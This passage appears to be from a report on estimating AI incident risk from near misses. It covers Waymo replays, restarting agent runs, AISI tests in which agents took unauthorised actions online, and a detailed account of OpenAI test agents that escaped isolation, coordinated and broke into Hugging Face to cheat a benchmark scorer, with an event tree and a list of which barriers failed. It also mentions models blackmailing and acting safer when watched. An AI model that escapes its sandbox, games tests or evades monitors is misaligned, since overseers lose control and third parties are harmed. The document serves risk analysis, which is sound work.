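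Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a catastrophe scenario and send it to a community of insurance underwriters, who estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency then combines these estimates with what is known from real events, publishes the result and writes the next scenario. Because the underwriters didn't invent the scenario, they are free to decide that its probability is close to zero. The paper models this process mathematically but does not test it.

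The model also puts a figure on what an analyst misses by relying on the historical record alone. If an imagined type of catastrophe happens λ times a year with an average loss of ξ, and the analyst would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

This comes to $80 million a year for a catastrophe that has a yearly rate of 1%, a loss of $10 billion and a 20% chance of occurring to the analyst. But λ and ξ are the underwriters' estimates, so if they have overestimated λ tenfold, the analyst's supposed error is also ten times too large. Carpenter and colleagues concede that the estimated losses can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens.

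Organisers could partly check the raters' estimates by including some real incidents. Raters would read about the early stages of, say, 50 past events without knowing how they ended, and estimate how likely each was to cause serious harm. If their estimates averaged 30% but only two of the 50 events caused serious harm, the organisers would know that the raters had overestimated the risk and could judge their other figures accordingly. Some probabilities would still be harder to estimate than others. Raters could look up how often backups fail, but not how likely Claude would be to delete the notes again if given the same instructions and files.

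## Measuring how often an incident would have ended worse by running it again

Anthropic could measure how likely Claude is to delete the notes again by giving it copies of the same files and the same instructions a few hundred times, on a computer where deletions do no harm, and counting how often it deletes the notes. *Replay* means running an AI system again from a recorded or reconstructed situation to see how often the outcome differs. It can replace some of the guesses in an event tree with counts. Seismologists can't do this with an earthquake, but makers of self-driving cars were doing something similar years before the current generation of AI agents.

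### Contacts that a safety driver prevented

In 2019 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, did nearly all its driving around Phoenix with a trained operator behind the wheel. The operator could take over at any moment, and Waymo calls each takeover a disengagement. If an operator took over and there was no collision, Waymo couldn't tell from the record alone whether the car would have avoided one by itself.

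Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo investigated this:

1. Take the software version that the car was running at the time, and give it the car's position and speed just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. Let the software drive on in simulation for a few seconds.
3. Check whether the simulated car overlaps at any point with the recorded position of another road user.
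4. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve, because they might have reacted to what the car did.
5. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

Waymo deliberately used the old software because its engineers had since learned from these same disengagements, so the test would have overstated the latest version's performance. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company also checks parts of the simulation against closed-course tests, for example to confirm that the simulated car brakes like the real one.

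In simulation, 27 disengagements led to contact, less than 0.1% of the total. The cars also had 20 real contacts. In two of these, the operator had made the impact milder, so the researchers counted the worse, simulated version instead. That gives 18 real and 29 simulated contacts over 6.1 million miles, and the researchers would not expect any of them to cause severe injuries. Including the simulated contacts raises the rate from one every 305,000 miles to one every 130,000.

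The simulations also change which kinds of accident seem most worrying. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. Only one was an angled collision, the type that happens when vehicles turn or cross at junctions, compared with 14 of the 29 simulated contacts. The operators had presumably been good at preventing these collisions. Of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated.

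### How other drivers respond

The fourth step depends on an assumption about how people respond. For simplicity, the model in the 2020 paper uses a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary a great deal. Suppose that in 1,000 disengagements the driver behind would have stopped in time only if attentive, and that 2% of drivers are looking at their phones. A model that treats every driver as attentive would produce no contacts, but the expected number is 20.

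Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements that looked harmless might have ended in a collision. In their only head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. They suggest that future work give each event a probability of contact, to account for a range of human responses.

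A badly chosen driver model can hide the danger completely. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a car following another that brakes suddenly. In a trial with the standard settings of a widely used driver model, the cars never made contact, because that model keeps very large gaps. Realistic results required a range of simulated drivers, from timid to aggressive.

Simulators that learn from recorded driving can have a similar fault. A *world model* is an AI system that takes a camera image and a planned path and generates video of what happens next. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing ones, Vista and GEM, on 100 recordings of real crashes. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In many of the others, the car left its planned path or the gap between the vehicles stopped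 closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving footage and almost always end safely, so the models had learned to generate safe endings for them.

The researchers' own model, which they also trained on accident videos, generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of 50 clips where none had happened. That false-positive rate may be acceptable for deciding whether to brake, but it would greatly inflate an estimate of how often near misses end badly. If one situation in 1,000 really led to a collision, a model with these error rates would generate collisions in about one in 12.

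These simulations are hard to check because real driving gives only one outcome per event. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gets its correct answers by running the same world several times in CARLA, a driving simulator, so it tests one simulation against another.

### Where the replay starts

Waymo has also run upward counterfactuals, which start from a disaster and test whether it could have ended better. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, with Waymo's software in place of one of the people involved.

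| Waymo's software replaces | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road user who caused the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The driver who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The perfect score in the top row has little to do with quick reactions. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one case in which the human driver had run a red light, and the software avoided the crash by obeying the speed limit and stopping. In every case where the outcome did not change, someone hit the car from behind.

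A newer paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober human driver who always has their eyes on the conflict. Out of 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The comparison is demanding because no real person drives so consistently, but a difference of two cases in 16 is weak evidence about which would do better in general.

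The choice of starting point affected the argument over a real incident. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and the police reported no injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) cited an estimate from the company's model that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, said a careful driver would have avoided the emergency by adjusting to the chaos of the school run.

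Both may be right. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, the model driver starts from whatever the automated car was doing before the conflict, so the test compares only last-moment reactions and can't reveal earlier mistakes. If the Santa Monica comparison worked the same way, the model human was also driving at 17 mph when the child appeared.

### Restarting an agent

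Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an AI agent may behave differently if given the same task twice. The log of an incident therefore records only one of the things the agent might have done.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured what else might have happened in runs where coding agents failed to fix software bugs. To return to step 30 of a failed run, for example, they set up a clean copy of the original environment and reran the agent's first 30 commands. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record. If anything differed, apart from details such as timestamps, they discarded the run. Otherwise, they gave the agent its original messages and let it continue with a new random seed and the number of steps it had left.

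The researchers reran the agent from many points in each of its 47 failed runs, using 331 continuations per run on average. The result is a curve showing the agent's chance of success after each step. The same procedure would work for a near miss if the researchers counted harmful endings instead of failed tests.

These curves also show that reading a log is an unreliable way to judge it. Four AI models marked the step where they thought each run had first gone wrong. At 66% of those steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only seven of the 162 answers matched the step where the chance of success dropped most. A human with a software background labelled a smaller set and found that step in two of 23 answers.

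For a replay of the Baude case, an analyst would hold these things fixed:

- the model version and its settings;
- the instructions and the conversation so far;
- the files, tools and permissions;
- the number of steps or amount of time left.

Only the random seed should change between runs. To test a perturbation, such as access to the law school's shared drive, the analyst makes only that change and reruns the whole set.

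Where the analyst restarts the run depends on what they want to measure. Restarting from Baude's first instruction measures how often Claude deletes the files. But a conditional severity probability assumes the deletion has already happened, just as nuclear analysts assume that equipment that failed in an incident stays failed. To estimate it, the analyst would restart after the deletion, perhaps with a request to repair the damage, and count how often Claude overwrites the lost files.

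Changes to the agent's own reasoning need more care, because an analyst who writes a new thought into the agent's log may wrongly conclude that the thought makes no difference. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which AI models resort to blackmail. They restarted the models' written reasoning after individual sentences, 100 times each. They also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect. The effects were much larger when the researchers selected sentences with the same meaning from those the model itself had produced at that point.

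### How many runs are enough

If *k* out of *n* runs end badly, the best single estimate of the probability is *p* = *k*/*n*. The 95% *Wilson interval*, which Shen and colleagues also use, gives a range of plausible values:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Bad outcomes | Runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 1.8% to 40% |
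| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% to 12% |

Ten runs can show that an outcome is neither almost certain nor almost impossible, but not much more. Beyond about a hundred runs, halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many. If none of *n* runs ends badly, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a bad outcome is about 3/*n*.

Restarting a run partway through can make rare outcomes easier to measure. Suppose that an agent reaches a dangerous point in 2% of runs and that 1% of continuations from such points end in serious harm, so that one full run in 5,000 does. An analyst who ran the whole task 3,000 times would probably see no serious harm. If the analyst instead did 1,000 full runs and 2,000 continuations from the dangerous points those runs reached, they would expect to see about 20 dangerous points and about 20 cases of serious harm.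 But the continuations have to start from all the dangerous points, because any single one may be unusually safe or unusually risky.

*RippleCP* (2026) restarts coding agents from the same saved state with and without an extra checkpoint, to test whether it helps them recover from a failure. It can't control the random seed, so a single pair of runs may make a helpful checkpoint look harmful, or the reverse. It therefore repeats unstable comparisons and keeps the contradictory results in the average.

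### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the few counts of dangerous agent behaviour that also gives the total number of runs. In July 2026 it was running cybersecurity exercises with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

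Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14%. But that average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

These intervals are too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity. Statisticians adjust for such dependence by calculating an *effective sample size*. For example, if runs came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 122 runs would carry as much information as 122/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 41, independent runs. The interval for the overall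 figure would then widen to between 3% and 21%. AISI's runs may have been more or less correlated than this example assumes.

The 8% figure also applies only to unusual conditions, so it can't be used to estimate how many agents would misbehave in everyday use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, though, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

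Repeated misbehaviour can be informative even without a count of all runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs of a test. The repetition makes a one-off accident unlikely, but calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable runs in which the model did not attack the site.

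### What gets in the way of a replay

A replay needs the original model, and companies withdraw old models. Outsiders can keep running a model whose weights are public, as Shen and colleagues did, but otherwise they depend on the developer for access. AISI's tests used configurations that are not commercially available, so most researchers couldn't repeat them.

Rerunning an incident on a newer model shows how that model would behave, not how likely the original model was to cause a worse outcome. OpenAI uses reruns on new models to predict their behaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. After the release, they compare the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the real one. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4,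 the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of 20 categories, so an analyst who reran a GPT-5.2 incident on GPT-5.4 could easily get the wrong probability.

Incomplete records also make incidents hard to replay. Even with complete lists of commands, Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because the other runs printed values that changed every time. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* save files and what the agent could see, but not the programs that were running. If incidents on live websites are both harder to reconstruct and more dangerous, replayable incidents will make agents look safer than they are.

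Small differences between the test set-up and the real service can matter more than the choice of conversations. OpenAI's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations showed that most of the error came from differences in the set-up. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

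An agent's surroundings include websites and people. Letting an agent repeat a dangerous action on a real website could cause the harm the analyst wants to study, so the analyst needs a substitute for the website. Williams and colleagues used one AI model to imitate the responses of tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, meaning the second model did about as well as chance.

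A simulated session can look realistic even if its outcomes don't occur at realistic rates. A simulated bank clerk who always spots a forged payment order would make every fraud look harmless, just as the cautious driver model prevented every crash.

Agents may also detect that they are in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it identified 98.9% to 100% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones, which is a strong reason to start from real logs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses logs of AISI's own coding work with Claude to separate clues to a test that come from the task from those that come from the computer environment. Clues in the task matter less because they would also be present in real use.

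The resulting error could be in either direction. The broker Upstox reports on its news site that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected scrutiny, which would make replays look too safe. But an agent that thinks it is attacking a fictional company may be more reckless than it would be with a real one. AISI still can't say when its agents understood that their actions were real.

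### Whether the model acts and whether anything stops it

Replay mostly measures what the model does. Whether its action leads to harm depends on the rest of the world:

Pr(harm) = Pr(model acts dangerously) × Pr(nothing stops it | model acts dangerously)

Suppose Anthropic replays the Baude case 500 times and Claude deletes the notes in 15 of them, or 3% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). If 2.2% of such deletions cause permanent loss, as in the earlier backup example, the overall probability of permanent loss is 0.03 × 0.022, or about one in 1,500. More replays would make the 3% more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty in the 2.2%, which depends on how people back up their files.

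AISI's result has the same gap. The 8.2% estimates only the first factor. For the second, none of the ten runs led to known harm, but that rules out only probabilities above 26%. Even this bound assumes that all ten attempts were equally serious, and they weren't. In the most serious case, the agent failed because a person refused to approve its work, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Measuring that vigilance would require studying people, similar to how companies send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many click.

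The two factors can also affect each other, because an agent may react to being stopped. AISI's most persistent agent kept trying after people challenged it. If each attempt had a 5% chance of getting past a reviewer, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a reviewer who has caught one trick may look harder for the next, or get tired of checking.

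## A worked example: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. The incident is unusually well documented. Both companies published detailed accounts, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 of the agents' logs. An analyst has far more information here than in the Baude case, though some of the most useful facts are still missing.

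### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can attack a program through one specified weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks are impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but this isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

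The agents were looking for clues about how the test's scorer worked. They had already found the correct answers by other means, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway, while a few refused.

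| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide it can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and rebuild it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
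| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face and start running commands on its servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose AI model was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

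Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, caught the intrusion after more than two days. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents had regained internet access, when the attack on Hugging Face was over. It went off only because agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator access to a computer cluster.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also put some private data in public datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported four affected accounts on four other services in its first public statement, which it later updated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, but Hugging Face was still checking whether the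 intruders had reached customers' data. OpenAI's customers and products were unaffected.

### Which barriers failed

| Barrier | State during the incident |
|---|---|
| Isolation of agents from the internet and from each other | Failed |
| OpenAI's response to earlier warnings | Failed |
| Limits on movement between Hugging Face's internal systems | Failed in part |
| Hugging Face's monitoring, and its ability to cut the agents off | Held, after more than two days |
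| Filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work | Deliberately off |
| The instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products | Deliberately off |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, but not on these tests |

OpenAI had left its product safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. The human failure is harder to excuse, because a team had noticed the messages between agents in late May. The leaders who handled the alert on July 5 either did not know about the messages or did not see how much they mattered. They fixed the faults they had found, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting.

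Safeguards also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

One possible barrier is hard to classify. On July 13 an agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live systems. OpenAI reports that the proposal was closed, but not who closed it. A barrier held if a Hugging Face engineer spotted the proposal, but if the agent withdrew it, nobody knows whether the barrier would have held.

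### OpenAI's upward counterfactual

OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. When it ran its automatic reviewer on a set of the agents' logs, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each log. In a new test, giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and software set-up could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitors it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

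All of these are upward counterfactuals. They help OpenAI decide what to fix, but they don't show how likely a worse outcome was.

They are also weaker than they look. ExploitGym asks for working attacks, so the filters would have flagged the agents' legitimate answers too, and OpenAI couldn't have run the test as intended with the filters on. OpenAI improved its reasoning monitors using what it had learned from this incident, an advantage Waymo took care to avoid in its replays. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used to measure the hundredfold drop, and it had already withdrawn the research model that led the attack.

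Most importantly, monitoring can flag an attack without anyone stopping it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents on June 27, but staff let them continue.

### Building the event tree

The tree starts early on July 12, when the agents had administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's monitoring worked, so under the nuclear scoring rule it keeps its ordinary chance of failing. Starting on July 8 would give a lower estimate, because agents that had only reached the internet might never have got into Hugging Face.

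An outcome counts as severe here if at least 100 organisations other than OpenAI and Hugging Face have confidential data leaked, are broken into, or go a day without a service they depend on. This is well short of a catastrophe, but the reports contain very little evidence for estimating the probability of something larger.

The tree has four branches. The first is whether the agents stay active inside Hugging Face for another week. If they do, the stated harm can happen in three ways.

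#### Another week inside

A worse outcome would have required Hugging Face to miss the agents for longer. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that alerts had taken longer to reach someone on weekends, but it doesn't show how close the company came to missing the attack altogether.

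The agents would also have had to keep going. METR found that many runs ended around the start of July 12, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, before the company cut the agents off. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. But later agents might have continued their work. On July 19, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server.

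This branch could plausibly last about a week at most. The alert on July 19 came from OpenAI's own systems, so it would presumably have gone off even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. By the next day, OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company.

#### A leak of more sensitive data

The agents could have reached more data. By the evening of July 12 they held credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, and they had already copied private files and put some of them in public places. Most of the private datasets that OpenAI describes were material for testing AI, as you would expect given that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

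The reports don't show how many customers' private files those credentials would have opened. An analyst who knew that number could judge whether a leak affecting 100 organisations would have required a deliberate search or only one careless download.

#### An outage

This branch has a precedent. Heavy use by agents knocked OpenAI's internal server offline late July 4, apparently by accident, and the replacement wasn't running until early July 6. The agents had controlled that server for about eight days, roughly as long as the extra week in this tree.

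Hugging Face's live service is presumably much sturdier than one internal server, but the company might have had to shut it down to get the agents out. An analyst would want to know which live systems the agents could have changed or deleted, and how quickly Hugging Face could have restored them.

#### Spread to further organisations

The agents had already entered accounts on four other services, and the data they took from Hugging Face included dozens of keys to outside companies' systems. Breaking into 100 organisations one at a time would still have required many more break-ins. They could have done it faster by tampering with software that Hugging Face's users download, but the company checked its published software and found no tampering.

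OpenAI and Hugging Face haven't published whose keys the agents took or what those keys could do. It is also unclear whether the agents would have used them for anything unrelated to the test.

### Multiplying through

The percentages in the table are the author's illustrations, and none comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face or METR. The last column shows how the final answer changes when one branch moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their central values.

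| Branch | Low | Central | High | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay active for another week | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.8% to 8.1% |
| If so, data from 100 organisations leaks | 2% | 5% | 15% | 2.7% to 5.0% |
| If so, Hugging Face is down for a day | 2% | 10% | 25% | 1.8% to 6.0% |
| If so, agents break into 100 organisations | 0.5% | 2% | 15% | 3.0% to 5.5% |

If the three kinds of harm are independent, the chance that none of them happens during the extra week is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%. The chance of at least one is therefore 16%, and the conditional severity probability is

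0.20 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98) = 3.2%

The estimate of 3.2% is about one chance in 31. With every branch at its low value, the estimate is 0.2%, and with every branch at its high value, it is 23%, about a hundred times as high. This wide range shows the uncertainty better than the single figure of 3.2% does.

The first branch affects the answer most, both because its range is wide and because it multiplies everything after it. Doubling the chance of another week inside doubles the answer, while doubling the chance of an outage raises it by only 57%. If an analyst were confident that the first figure lay between 15% and 25%, the outage would affect the answer more.

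Two simplifications affect the estimate, one making it too low and the other too high. First, the tree leaves out serious harm before Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, although someone with administrator access can do a lot of damage in an hour. Giving such early harm a 1% chance would add 0.8 percentage points, for a total of 4.0%. Second, the tree treats the three harms as independent, although an agent reckless enough to cause one may well cause another. If they overlapped completely, only the most likely of the three would count, and the original estimate would fall to 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%.

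### A scenario to discard

Analysts may be tempted to add a branch in which the agents set out to do as much damage as possible, by wiping Hugging Face's servers or hiding malicious code in its most popular models. The agents may have had enough access to try. The scenario is easy to picture and would produce far larger losses than anything in the tree.

A scenario in which the agents wipe the servers fails two of the plausibility tests. It doesn't follow a known causal link, because the published evidence shows agents trying to pass a test, and wiping the servers would have destroyed the clues they were looking for. It also isn't a small change, because agents with a different goal would have behaved differently from the start, and the analyst would be describing another incident.

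The tree still includes damage the agents could have caused without malice. They could have overloaded Hugging Face by accident, as they did OpenAI's server, or tampered with shared software because they thought it would help them cheat. They had already replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's storage with their own version for that reason, although OpenAI found no sign that anything else had used the replacement.

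New evidence could justify reconsidering the sabotage scenario. METR's investigation, by agreement, did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the logs, and warns that this may have made its account of the agents too charitable.

### Where careful analysts could still differ

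Commentators disagree about what kind of event this was. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees it mainly as a failure of ordinary security, because OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents share a component with network access. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". These views are compatible, since poor isolation can give dangerous agents the chance to attack. Both writers could accept the same tree and still make very different predictions about the next incident.

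Two analysts could also disagree about how far the agents would have gone. The best evidence would come from replaying the research model from July 12 against a realistic copy of Hugging Face. But OpenAI has encrypted the model and blocked access even for its own researchers, and METR couldn't query it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. That would show how often such behaviour had occurred before, but not what the agents would have done with another week.

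The biggest disagreement in the tree is about the first branch, and OpenAI could narrow it by disclosing why so many runs ended on July 12. If the runs had reached a limit that OpenAI set in advance, most of the attackers would have stopped whether or not Hugging Face noticed them. An analyst could then defend a probability near 5% that they would have stayed inside for another week, which gives a final estimate of 0.8%. If an unrelated fault ended the runs, Hugging Face was lucky, and a probability closer to 50% would be easier to defend. The final estimate would then be about 8%.

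## From single incidents to an estimate of tail risk

The Hugging Face tree gives a probability for one incident. An insurer or a regulator would rather know how many disasters of a given size to expect in a year, and an analyst has to combine many incidents to estimate that.

### Adding up near misses

The basic method is to add the conditional severity probabilities of all recorded incidents and divide by the exposure. If *p*ᵢ(*ℓ*) is the probability that incident *i* would have reached harm level *ℓ*, and *T* is the exposure, the estimated rate is

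λ(*ℓ*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*ℓ*) / *T*

Woo's Montserrat formula is the same calculation for a single type of precursor.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain why this should work. In principle, the expected number of accidents can be calculated by taking every condition that could start one, multiplying the chance that it arises by the chance that it then leads to an accident, and adding up the results. Nobody knows how likely every condition is to arise, but more likely conditions appear more often in the record. Adding up the chance that each recorded event would lead to an accident therefore gives roughly the same total.

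Suppose, using invented numbers, a group of companies logs five incidents in two years, during which their AI agents work for ten million hours.

| Incident | $1 million or more | $10 million or more | $100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes customer records, and a backup restores them | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Agent pays the wrong account, and the bank reverses it | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Agent publishes private files, and nobody downloads them | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
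| Agent breaks into a supplier's server, and the supplier cuts it off | 40% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Agent takes an online shop down for a day, which costs $2 million | 100% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

If the companies expect their agents to work 20 million hours next year, twice the exposure in the log, they should expect twice as many losses. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number) if losses arrive independently and at a steady rate. Doing this for each level gives three points on an exceedance curve.

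| Loss of at least | Expected number next year | Yearly probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.0 | 98% | 1 year |
| $10 million | 0.40 | 33% | 3 years |
| $100 million | 0.040 | 3.9% | 26 years |

No incident in the log cost more than $2 million, so an analyst who counted only losses would leave the bottom two rows empty.

But most of the total in the bottom row comes from one incident, the break-in at the supplier, which contributes 0.015 of the 0.020. The NRC warns that its own totals don't distinguish many minor precursors from one or two serious ones. Wheatley and colleagues treat the number of precursors as random and each score as an independent draw. On those assumptions, the standard error of the sum is roughly the square root of Σ*p*ᵢ², which here is 0.015, or about three-quarters of the estimate. This accounts for chance in which incidents happened, but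 not for mistakes in the percentages.

### Why the sum is too high

Even if every percentage is right and no incident is missing, the sum overstates the accident rate. Suppose AI agents attempt something dangerous 100 times a year. A filter misses 10% of the attempts, and a human reviewer independently misses 5% of those that get past the filter. The true accident rate is 100 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 a year.

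The table shows the scores the analyst would add up in an average year under the nuclear scoring rule, which assigns each barrier that worked its usual probability of failing.

| What happened | Attempts per year | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stopped it | 90 | 0.005 | 0.450 |
| The filter missed it and the reviewer stopped it | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Both missed it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 |
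| Sum | 100 | | 1.425 |

The sum is nearly three times the true rate because adding the rows counts the same path to disaster three times. Each row is an estimate of the same accident rate, made at a different stage, and each is close to 0.5 because it is either exact or slightly low. With *n* independent barriers that each seldom fail, the sum is nearly *n* + 1 times the true rate.

In practice, the NRC leaves out most disturbances in which all the safety equipment worked. Dropping the top row lowers the sum to 0.975, still about twice the true rate.

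The people who ran the nuclear programme knew about this early on. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, worked out the case of a single barrier that fails *i* times in *N* real events. The analyst counts each failure as 1 and each success as *i*/*N*, so the total number of failures on the event trees is

*i* + (*N* − *i*) × *i*/*N* ≈ 2*i*

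With ten failures in 100 events, the event trees contain 19.

The overcount shrinks if a barrier fails more often in real emergencies than in tests. Cottrell and colleagues took most of their failure rates from tests. If the same barrier had failed in only 1% of tests, and the analyst used that rate for the 90 successes, the trees would contain 10.9 failures, close to the real ten. So the size of the bias depends on how much an emergency raises the barriers' failure rates, which the analyst may not know.

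Wheatley and colleagues raise a related problem with accidents that did happen. The NRC gives the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island a score of 1, but a valve that stuck open there could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage. This accident adds 2.3 per 10,000 reactor-years to their estimate for the United States, while all the other American precursors together add 2.5.

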